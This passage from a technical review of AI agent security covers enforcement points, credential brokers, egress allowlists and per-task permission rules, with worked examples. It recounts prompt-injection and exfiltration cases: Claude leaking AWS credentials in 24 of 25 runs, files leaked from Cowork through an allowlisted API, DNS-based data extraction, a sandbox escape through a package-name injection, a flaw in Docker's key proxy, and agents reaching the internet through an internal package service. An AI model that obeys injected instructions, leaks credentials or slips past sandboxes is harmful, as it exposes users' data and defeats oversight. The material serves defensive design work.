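| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model checks every call | Complete | Substantial | Substantial |
| Audit | Tamper-resistant records connect actions to people | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |

A "complete" rating applies only within a mechanism's own scope. A sandbox is rated complete for runtime enforcement, but it can't determine whether an email to a customer is appropriate. Capabilities, the tokens Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem, are rated complete for narrowing rights. However, the review found only design arguments for systems of agents built entirely on capabilities.

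The ten mechanisms in the review are weakest at limiting the access an agent accumulates. Eight do nothing to limit it. The review gives a partial rating to information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, and to tokens that record an action's history. None of the ten compares everything an agent has gathered with what its original task required.

Two authors separately rated the 70 combinations of mechanism and requirement and resolved their nine disagreements by discussion. They relied on published documentation and did not audit live systems, and a solution could exist outside the literature they searched. For now, a company that wants to limit accumulated access mostly has to use the crude method of giving each agent fewer data sources and fewer ways to send data out.

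### Where the check happens

Someone also has to choose where to enforce each limit. A system can check a request at several points between the model and the data, and different information is available at each point.

| Place | What it can take into account | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the model's context | Hostile text, or a mistake by the model |
| Harness | The task, the proposed call and, if the harness tracks it, the text that led to the call | A call by another route, such as a command line or a sub-agent's own connection |
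| Gateway | The token, the operation and its inputs | A direct connection to the service, or a permitted call made for the wrong reason |
| Target service | The caller's identity, the operation and the record | A valid request made for the wrong reason |

Surapani and colleagues do not count the prompt as an enforcement point. An instruction such as "never issue refunds" may make the model less likely to attempt a refund, but it does not block the call if the model tries.

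A user might ask a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings when one invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the harness can refuse to send the email because the user asked only for a summary and the request came from an invitation. The check doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack, but it does need a record of where the request came from. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. Unless the token carries more information, the gateway must either block all outside email or let this one through.

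Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together, because a check close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the data is harder to avoid. Microsoft likewise recommends that each service re-check the caller's role and scope on every call, instead of trusting that earlier software did so. Surapani and colleagues estimate that the more detailed checks could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with microseconds for a simple fixed rule, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one session.

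AWS gives the target service some of the missing information. When a request comes through one of the MCP servers that AWS runs, the server marks the request. A company can then write a policy that lets a developer delete stored files but makes the storage service deny the same deletion when the request carries the mark.

An agent can avoid the mark by running AWS commands directly from a command line, and the denial then no longer applies. AWS says the role, the boundary and the organisation's limits then become the main controls. If the company runs its own MCP server, the server's code has to add the mark, so the company must also trust that nobody has altered that code.

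Denials can also stop working when a platform changes. AWS once had separate permissions for using its MCP server, and some customers blocked agents by denying those permissions. AWS says these denials no longer have any effect and customers must rewrite them to use the mark. A company that missed the change would still see the old denial in its policy. OpenAI's advice to test a restricted request after each change applies here, and the shop should run the test both through the connector and from a command line.

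## How can an agent use a credential without holding it?

A narrow role restricts anyone who uses the support agent's credential, including a thief, but the checks in the harness restrict only the agent. Someone who copies the order system's API key can send requests from any computer, and the order system will accept them until the shop cancels the key. Security engineers therefore try to keep credentials where the agent can't read them but still let it make requests that need them.

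### Where an agent comes across secrets

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a user pastes an API key into a chat. The key enters the context window, the text the model works from. The surrounding software may then copy it into the conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message does not remove those copies.

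| Place | How a secret gets there | What the exposure allows |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | An administrator sets a key for the agent's tools to use | Programs that the agent starts can usually read it |
| Configuration file | Someone follows a connector's set-up instructions | Anyone who can open the file can copy the key, and publishing the project publishes the key too |
| Context window | A user pastes it, or a tool prints it | The model can repeat it in an answer or pass it to another tool |
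| Log | The harness or a tool records a whole request or reply | Everyone with access to the logs can use it |
| Memory | The agent saves notes for later sessions | The secret can reappear in an unrelated task |
| Cloud metadata service | The cloud provider supplies a role's credentials to the running machine | Any code on that machine can request them |

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that check for conflicts with the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

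Logs can expose secrets without any attack on the agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) disclosed that its toolkit for building agents had written full, unmasked prompts and responses into customers' logs. If one of the shop's staff had pasted a key into a prompt, colleagues with access to the logs could have found it.

### How many secrets are exposed

Skills from marketplaces also leak credentials, mostly through carelessness. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills sampled from the SkillsMP marketplace, or 3.1 per cent. The researchers judged 437 of these skills careless and 83 malicious. To find the leaks, they searched each skill's text and code for signs of credential handling, then ran 3,156 flagged skills in isolation with traceable fake keys. The true share could be higher, because they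 ran only skills that the search had flagged.

Printed output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. A programmer may add a line that prints a token during testing and forget to remove it. This does little harm on the programmer's own machine, but an agent's harness feeds printed output back to the model, so the token enters the context window. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token that can obtain new ones.

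Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal use, but their own test results suggest fewer. They classified 237 as leaking when the material the skills read contained hostile instructions, but at most once in three ordinary runs.

Some developers had written real keys into their skills. About 72 per cent of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted programming, but without knowing the rate among all skills, we can't tell whether AI made the mistake more likely. After developers removed the keys, more than 50 independent copies of the projects still contained them. Only cancelling a key at the service makes such copies harmless.

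Connectors have a similar problem. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, reports in its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that it found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, and that set-up documentation often tells users to put credentials there. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), 2,117 of those secrets, about 9 per cent, were valid. Neither figure shows what share of MCP users expose a secret.

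*Agent Authenticator* also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Most of these servers could not use the short-lived delegated tokens that OAuth makes possible. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) scanned 10,655 servers and found some that leaked access tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details.

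### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

A vault is a service that stores secrets and controls who may use them. Some vaults can also issue temporary credentials, so the agent's software never needs the permanent one. For the support agent, this could work as follows:

1. An administrator stores the order system's permanent credential in the vault and writes a rule that lets the support agent read orders.
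2. When a task begins, the harness proves its identity to the vault.
3. The vault checks the rule and obtains a token that can read orders for five minutes.
4. The harness sends that token with each lookup until it expires.

The second step brings the original problem back if the harness proves its identity with a password from a configuration file.

Workload identity federation removes that password. A workload is a running program, and federation means that one system accepts another's statement about who the program is. OpenAI recommends it for agents wherever services support it. The process has four steps:

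1. The shop configures the order system to trust identity statements from the platform where the agent runs, but only for one named workload.
2. When the agent starts, the platform gives it a short-lived signed statement that names the workload. A SPIFFE identity document can serve this purpose.
3. The harness presents the statement to the order system's authorisation server.
4. The server checks the signature, the workload's name and whether the statement was meant for this server, then returns a short-lived access token.

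No one has to store a shared secret, so there isn't one to leave in a configuration file. But with either vault-issued tokens or federation, the harness still holds a working token. If the harness runs in the same environment as the agent's code, a misled agent may be able to read the token and send it to an attacker, who can use it until it expires.

### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

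A proxy, a program that passes requests between systems, can keep even the short-lived token away from the agent. The agent sends its request without the real credential, and the proxy adds the credential before forwarding the request. Such a proxy is one kind of credential broker, a trusted service that holds secrets and uses or issues them for the agent.

Suppose a customer writes to ask where order 4417 is. The shop runs the agent's code in a sandbox, with the proxy outside it.

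1. The model reads the ticket and requests the order-lookup tool with the number 4417.
2. Code in the sandbox sends the request to the proxy, along with a session token that works only there.
3. The proxy checks the session token and confirms that the request is an order lookup at the order system's address.
4. The proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the request.
5. The order system checks the access token and returns the order.
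6. The proxy records the request, removes any credentials from the reply and passes the reply back to the sandbox, which gives it to the model.

The table shows which information reaches each part during this lookup.

| | Model | Sandbox | Proxy | Order system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's ticket | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The order number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The session token | No, unless code in the sandbox prints it | Yes | Yes | No |
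| The order system's access token | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The order details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thief could still copy the session token, so the proxy should accept it only from this sandbox. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that does this by identifying the program on the other end of the connection. Each request must also carry a fresh number and timestamp, which stops an attacker from resending a recorded request.

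Jin and colleagues argue that a broker should not forward whatever the agent sends, because the agent could have the credential sent to another address or hide a different request inside a permitted one. In CapSeal, the agent first asks for permission to make one kind of request, such as a chat request to one AI service. If policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only for that kind of request.

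When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the operation, the address, the size of the request and the format of its contents. It also rejects any credential that the agent supplies. The broker adds the real credential only after these checks. For SSH, a protocol for running commands on other machines, the broker runs an approved command itself. Letting the agent sign its own SSH logins would hide the key but still leave the agent with broad access.

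Anthropic uses a narrower proxy in the web version of Claude Code. The agent's sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the agent is changing only the branch it was given. It then attaches the real GitHub token.

Kenney and colleagues tested whether a broker of this kind exposes its credentials. They work for Corvic, which makes the product they tested. Code in the product's sandbox completed a GitHub request that required a login, without holding a credential. The researchers then found no credential in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 common file locations, or in the replies from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

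The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other checks. But the researchers ran only 16 checks and didn't test what happens when a server redirects a request to another address. They also found a connector whose settings put the key in the wrong part of the request. The vault still protected the key, but the provider refused the request.

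A broker also protects only the requests that go through it. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents unattended, has a proxy that adds credentials to MCP tool calls and "supported API calls". *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises customers to check any other service before the agent goes live. If the proxy doesn't support the shop's courier, for example, a hurried developer may put the courier's API key in the sandbox.

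### Claude Cowork's keychain

Anthropic's Cowork applies the same idea on an employee's own computer by running code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The employee's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives only the session's reduced token, which Anthropic can revoke separately. If a hostile document misleads the agent, the code the agent runs in the virtual machine won't find any saved passwords there.

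Anthropic at first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which meant that a failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. It later moved the software that calls the model out of the virtual machine and kept the agent's code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code can reach.

Local connectors also moved outside, where Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs. An administrator therefore has to consider separately which credentials each connector can reach.

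The keychain can't protect secrets stored elsewhere. If the folder the employee chooses for Cowork contains a file of API keys, the keys enter the virtual machine with it. An attacker can also supply a key. In one case reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude to use the attacker's API key, and Anthropic responded by making a proxy reject every key except the session's token.

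### The AgentCore finding

AWS's AgentCore supplies temporary credentials for the execution role through a metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine running the agent can query. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that any code running on that machine can read the credentials, whether or not it belongs to the agent.

In September 2026 BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, published a way to use untrusted text to run code on such a machine. AWS's Python toolkit includes a function that installs software packages in Code Interpreter, an AgentCore sandbox. The researcher Sergio Garcia found that a specially written package name could make the sandbox run a command that could read the role's credentials. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), the name could come from a user,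 from content the agent was processing or from an untrusted project's list of required packages.

The attack needed a vulnerable version of the toolkit, input that an attacker could influence, and a Code Interpreter with a role attached. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) quotes Garcia as saying, "We didn't need to break into anything." The isolation kept the command inside the sandbox, but AWS had made the credentials available there.

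AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the original flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Garcia found a way around the first fix, and AWS released a second in July, in version 1.18.1. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) tells customers to upgrade or, if they can't, to keep untrusted or model-generated text out of the function.

BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach a role to a Code Interpreter that doesn't need AWS access, because that leaves no credentials to steal. The service that hosts the agent does require a role, so a thief who steals its credentials can do whatever the role allows. Mascellino reports that the thief's activity can look legitimate in AWS's logs.

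Some people and programs inside the company can also reach the same credentials. BeyondTrust found that one AWS permission lets its holder run commands on the agent's machine without going through the model or its safeguards. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes that permission, so an administrator who grants the policy for convenience may also be granting access to every role the company's agents use.

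### Misuse without theft

An attacker may be able to misuse the credential without stealing it. Suppose the attacker submits a ticket instructing the support agent to look up another customer's order and put the address in its reply. The lookup has the right format and goes to the right service, so the proxy adds the access token. The proxy never received the ticket, so it has no basis for blocking the lookup.

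Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12 and the score for a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements about their employer's product, but the pattern makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce the rights attached to it.

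A broker can make misuse slower or narrower. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents whose keys an audit had found in start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The design moves the keys to a proxy beside each agent. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the proxy, but the proxy limits their number, size and destination. In the shop, such limits would hinder an attempt to copy every order but would not stop a single lookup of the wrong customer. Preventing that would still require a rule that ties each lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket.

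### Ending access

Brokers differ in how quickly they can cut off an agent. A proxy handles every request, so it can refuse the next one, which is how CapSeal's broker cancels a handle immediately. A vault can only refuse to issue more tokens, and those it has already issued may keep working until they expire.

When a company suspends an agent, OpenAI advises it to stop issuing the agent new credentials, end the agent's current tasks and notify the services the agent uses. OpenAI also advises the company to then verify that the old credentials no longer work.

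Companies often leave permanent keys active even after they leak. GitGuardian retested exposed credentials that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. If a permanent key held in a vault or proxy leaks, someone still has to replace it, but they can do so in one place.

### When the broker fails

Moving many keys into one broker makes the broker more attractive to attackers. Jin and colleagues call it "a high-value target" and propose running its most sensitive parts in protected hardware. That could help if an attacker controls the rest of the machine, but it would not correct a mistake in the broker's rules.

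Docker Sandboxes, which isolates AI coding agents, keeps developers' API keys outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds them to requests. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw through which a third-party kit, a packaged configuration for an agent, could defeat this protection. After a developer approved a kit that sends an OpenAI key to OpenAI, the kit's publisher could release an update that sent the request to the publisher's own server, and the proxy would add the real key.

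According to Docker's description of the flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the product recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them for third-party kits. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this missing check. The developer gave informed consent, but the proxy did not apply it to the later request.

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, and that the product's security logs did not show the proxy adding the key. Docker rated the flaw as medium severity (5.6 out of 10) because it could be exploited only if the developer had approved the service and then run the altered kit. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, and SC Media advises users to upgrade and review their earlier approvals.

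Leaving keys in agents' files would have been worse, because the kit could then have read them without exploiting a flaw in the proxy. But a company that trusts its broker may give it more powerful keys than it would leave in a file. The shop should give the broker a credential that can only read orders, not the administrator's key.

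## How do limits on network egress work, and where do they fail?

A support agent whose credential can only read orders can still see customers' names and addresses, and if misled, it may try to send them to an outsider. Limits on network egress restrict which outside systems the agent can reach. They can stop a leak even when nobody has recognised the attack, but only if the data is bound for a destination the shop hasn't allowed.

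### How traffic leaves a sandbox

When a program contacts a website, it first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address, usually with encryption, and sends a request. The request has a method, such as GET to fetch data, POST to send it or DELETE to remove it. It also has a path, such as /orders/4417, and often a credential that identifies an account.

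An egress limit starts by blocking all outbound traffic. The sandbox's only route out is a proxy that the agent can't alter, so a program that bypasses the proxy can't connect. The proxy forwards only requests that a rule permits. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this arrangement. On Linux, each sandboxed command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The list of allowed domains starts empty.

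When OpenAI's Codex runs in the cloud, the agent also starts work with internet access off unless the customer has enabled it, although the set-up scripts that run first have full access (OpenAI, *Agent internet access*). *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a virtual machine that has no network card and can only pass requests to a program on the host computer.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, Claude Code normally runs commands without it if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start in these cases, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require.

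Egress rules usually need to identify outside services by name, because their numerical addresses change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends name-based rules for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. In its design, an agent can reach only the name service, a gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, usually just the one that serves the AI model. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually have no outside access.

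A proxy can also check a request's method and path. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes ordered lists of rules that end by refusing everything else. For tasks involving software in the Go programming language, agents could download packages from a public service, but that service also supplied later versions of the project an agent was working on, which could contain the answer. The engineers therefore put rules denying that project and its copies ahead of the rule allowing Go packages.

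### Routes the rules must cover

A name lookup sends a message to an outside server, and the name can carry data. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code blocked ordinary web requests but permitted lookups. The security company Check Point showed that an attacker could use these lookups to extract a user's data and send commands back to the sandbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence of real attacks.

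Tracekit Box removes the route by having the host, not the virtual machine, look up every name. The Kubernetes design leaves the name service open to agents, so a company that follows it should check which outside names the service will look up for them.

The proxy also has to check the address that a DNS lookup returns, because an allowed name could resolve to an internal address, such as that of a cloud metadata service. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to such addresses. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

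A website can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the program to a different address. If the program follows the redirect from inside the sandbox, the new request goes through the proxy, which must check it as strictly as the first.

An allowed service that fetches other addresses for its callers is harder to control, because the service makes the second connection itself and that connection never reaches the proxy. Ghosh gives Go's public package service as an example and acknowledges that Tracekit Box can't stop such a host from passing data on. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test reached the internet by exploiting an internal package service they were allowed to use.

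OpenAI has since begun placing separate network limits on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster of machines. *SNAS* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with one check on the machine that runs the sandbox and a second at the proxy, so an attacker who defeats the first still has to get past the second.

Limits must also cover child processes, the programs that other programs start. An installer, for example, may run scripts written by a package's author. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a tool that checks a code change, as described, but also deletes a system file. The agent's record of the call doesn't show the deletion. A tool could also send out data without the record showing it. Claude Code's sandbox therefore applies its limits to each command and every process the command starts, and OpenAI describes the same coverage for Codex's destination rules.

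Some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict its web-fetching tool, which has separate permission rules. Connectors on the user's machine run with the user's full access. If the shop ran its ticket connector this way, the connector could contact any website, while the agent's commands could reach only two. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

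Cowork has a similar gap. Its web search and web fetch bypass the egress limits entirely, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe a test environment for coding agents that by default disables searches run on the AI provider's computers, because that traffic never passes through the environment's proxy. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same egress rules to browsing, APIs, messaging, email, commands and skills, and names NemoClaw as the only agent that filters traffic this widely.

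### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. An agent that can write to any file can get around a network limit by changing a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, with the user's normal network access. Claude Code therefore has its sandbox stop commands from changing its own settings files, even in folders the agent may otherwise edit.

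Its limits on reading are looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to protect. If no one does, the network limit is the main obstacle to sending those credentials elsewhere.

### The February 2026 exercise

In an Anthropic exercise where neither limit applied, Claude sent out an employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher's email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how Claude handled that prompt and can't be used to estimate how many employees would fall for such an email.

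The model-level defences had little to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction and the rest of the prompt read like routine set-up work. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. A more cautious model might have flagged a set-up task that sent credentials elsewhere, but some legitimate work also uses credentials with outside services.

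Limiting either file access or network traffic would have stopped the leak, but the network limit depends on the exact setting. In an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user to approve a new domain, and an employee who had just agreed to run the prompt might well have approved it. A strict allowlist blocks unlisted domains without giving the user that choice.

When staff shared the prompt on Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt could now reach an agent without anyone tricking an employee. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

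Even a strict allowlist would have failed if the attacker had chosen a destination on the list. Researchers had demonstrated this in Cowork a month earlier.

### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine blocked most outside domains but allowed Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that this one domain was enough to leak a user's files.

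In the security company's demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and then uploaded a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded one of the confidential files to Anthropic's file storage, using an API key that the document supplied. The key was the attacker's, so the file went into the attacker's account. The file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

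PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. In a test with a different document, it got Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to such attacks, to leak customer records the same way. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the problem.

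The proxy had worked as designed, since it checked the destination and found it on the allowlist. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as "a capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. Here, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic customer's account.

Anthropic's fix was the proxy that rejects every key except the session's own token. An upload with that token can still succeed, but the file should end up in the user's own account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

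This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. The servers treated the attacker's key as valid. However, code that took over the whole virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic could add this check easily because it runs the service and issues the tokens. Other allowlists have the same weakness when they include services run by someone else. In *Caging the Agents*, the healthcare company's operations agents are allowed to reach an AI model and the messaging interfaces of Slack and Telegram. This stops them from contacting arbitrary email servers, as the paper says, but anyone can open an account on Slack or Telegram, so a rule that checks only the domain doesn't control who receives a message.

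OpenAI's ready-made list of domains for software downloads has about 70 entries, including GitHub, GitLab and Google, where anyone can store files in their own accounts. OpenAI lets customers restrict requests to GET and two other methods that normally change nothing, which blocks ordinary uploads. Some data could still leave in the URL of a GET request.

Houlamy and colleagues take a stricter approach to the AI provider's domain. Agents in their environment reach the provider through a relay that adds the credential itself and by default forwards only requests to the model, so an agent can't use the provider's file storage through it. They acknowledge that every other domain on a task's list still gives agents access to the whole service behind it.

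### Three requests under two rules

Suppose the support agent uses a ticket system at tickets.example, which also serves hundreds of other companies. The agent's job is to read the shop's tickets and save draft replies. The shop could write either of these rules:

```
Domain-only rule
  allow  tickets.example
  deny   everything else

Detailed rule
  allow  GET   tickets.example/tickets/*   with the shop's token
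  allow  POST  tickets.example/drafts      with the shop's token
  deny   everything else
```

A hostile ticket then leads the agent to attempt two harmful requests alongside an ordinary one.

| Request | Method | Account | Domain-only rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply to a customer | POST | The shop's | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a complaint | DELETE | The shop's | Allowed | Refused because of the method |
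| Save a "draft" full of customer records | POST | A stranger's | Allowed | Refused because of the account |

The domain-only rule allows all three requests because they go to the same domain. The ticket system might still refuse the deletion if the agent's role doesn't include it. The role doesn't limit the last request, which uses the stranger's credential and rights. That request also has the same method and path as a legitimate draft, so only the account check stops it.

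The proxy can check the account by comparing the token in each request with the one the shop issued. If the proxy is also the credential broker, it can discard any credential the agent sends and add the shop's token.

The detailed rule has limits too. Some services use POST for every operation, including deletions, so the proxy would have to read the request body. A draft that gives one customer another customer's address would also pass, because it goes to the right place in the right account.

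### What the limits cost

Most database drivers and ordinary remote-login programs ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to an allowed host. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in the sandbox at all. Users can exclude a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic advises making such exceptions as narrow as possible.

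A blocked request is easier to handle if the agent learns why it failed. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* returns a refusal with a reason, so tools fail at once instead of waiting for an answer. The proxy also has an audit mode that logs what a policy would block without blocking it. The shop could run its agent in that mode for a week to find entries missing from its list before enforcing it.

Houlamy and colleagues provide some evidence on how much these restrictions reduce an agent's success. Two coding agents attempted the same tasks twice in the original benchmarks and twice in the restricted environment. Together they passed 525 of 718 attempts in the original setting and 517 of 718 in the restricted one. The median attempt took five seconds longer in the restricted environment for one agent and one second longer for the other. That environment also turned off web search and discarded software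 installed outside the task's files, so the network limits alone may have had an even smaller effect. But the comparison left out tasks that couldn't be converted to the restricted environment, some of which needed a running service.

Somebody also has to maintain the list of allowed domains. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error. *Caging the Agents* reports that services' addresses changed and that developers needed temporary exceptions. If nobody removes an exception, it becomes permanent. A broad ready-made list takes less work but allows many more functions.

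Encryption hides most of what detailed rules need to check. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name the program gives. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list. Tracekit Box makes this harder by requiring the name in the opening message of an encrypted connection to match the requested host. It also refuses connections that hide the name, but it still can't read the contents of most connections.

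The proxy can check methods, paths and tokens only if the company lets it decrypt the traffic. Programs will reject the proxy unless they trust its certificate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing such a certificate in the operating system's store of trusted certificates and in the separate stores that some programming languages use, then configuring common package managers to accept it. The proxy can then read every password and customer record that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as a credential broker.

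Isolation can also make security monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, this software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

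The proxy can restore some of that visibility. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes request logs that identify the sandbox behind each request, which would help an investigator trace a suspicious connection. But Anthropic points out that when a misled agent sends data through a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To detect the leak, the security team would need another sign, such as an unusual amount of data.

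### When the agent must browse the web or send email

An allowlist works when the shop knows in advance which sites the agent needs. If the agent only has to check parcel deliveries, the shop can list its couriers' sites. If the agent has to search the open web, any page it opens could contain hostile instructions, and any site it contacts could receive data.

The safest remedy is to keep private data away from the agent that browses. The shop could use a separate browsing agent that has no access to orders or tickets and returns a short answer to the support agent. The browsing agent could leak little beyond the question it received. Its answer could still contain hostile text, so the support agent would still need its own limits.

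When one agent must do both jobs, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a proxy that inspects the traffic, plus human approval. Tracekit Box can hold a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while someone on the host machine decides. This works for an occasional new site, but frequent requests would probably bring back the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts.

Email is also difficult, because the email service's domain has to be on the list and is the same for every recipient, so the list can't limit who receives a message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore recommends limiting which accounts an agent can contact. The shop could allow replies only to the address on the ticket, and have the email gateway take that address from the ticket system instead of from the agent.

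The shop can also limit how much an agent sends out at once. *Connection Escrow* (2026) caps the rate of permitted connections, so an agent that suddenly opens many slows down even if each one matches a rule. A similar cap on replies would make it harder to send out the whole customer list in small pieces.

Neither limit stops an attacker from using a ticket to get another customer's address into the reply, because whoever writes the ticket is the approved recipient. Preventing this still requires a rule that restricts each lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket, or a staff member who checks the reply before it goes out.

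## Can permissions be fitted to each task automatically?

The support agent's role has to cover everything the agent might do in a day, so it grants more access than almost any single task needs. Locating a parcel takes one order lookup, but the role also lets the agent read every other order, because other tasks will need them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same problem with a coding assistant. A developer connects it to GitHub with an older type of access token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can open. Summarising the open issues of one repository needs only two tools, both read-only. A token limited to reading that repository would be much safer, but the developer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

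Nobody can write a new role by hand for every request, so researchers have tried to get software to do it.

### Progent: rules for each call

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its inputs. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

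Suppose a staff member asks the support agent to draft a reply to ticket 882. The rules might be:

```
allow  read_ticket  when ticket = 882
allow  save_draft   when ticket = 882
```

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write these first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider wrote. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) similarly predicts the most a coding agent may do, and makes this prediction before any text from the repository reaches the agent.

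The order number is in the ticket, though, so the first rules can't include it. After the agent reads the ticket, the model proposes another rule:

```
allow  read_order   when order = 4417
```

The ticket may contain hostile instructions, so Progent does not trust the model's proposal. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the test is:

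```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)   nothing extra is allowed: apply the new rules
otherwise      something extra is allowed: ask for approval
```

The lookup rule needs approval because it adds a call. If the first rules had allowed lookups of any order, a restriction to order 4417 would have taken effect automatically, because the agent's permissions can shrink without approval but can't grow.

The solver can't determine whether an extra permission is appropriate. If an attacker submits a ticket asking about another customer's order, the approval request differs from a legitimate one only in the order number. The person approving it would have to check whose order it is.

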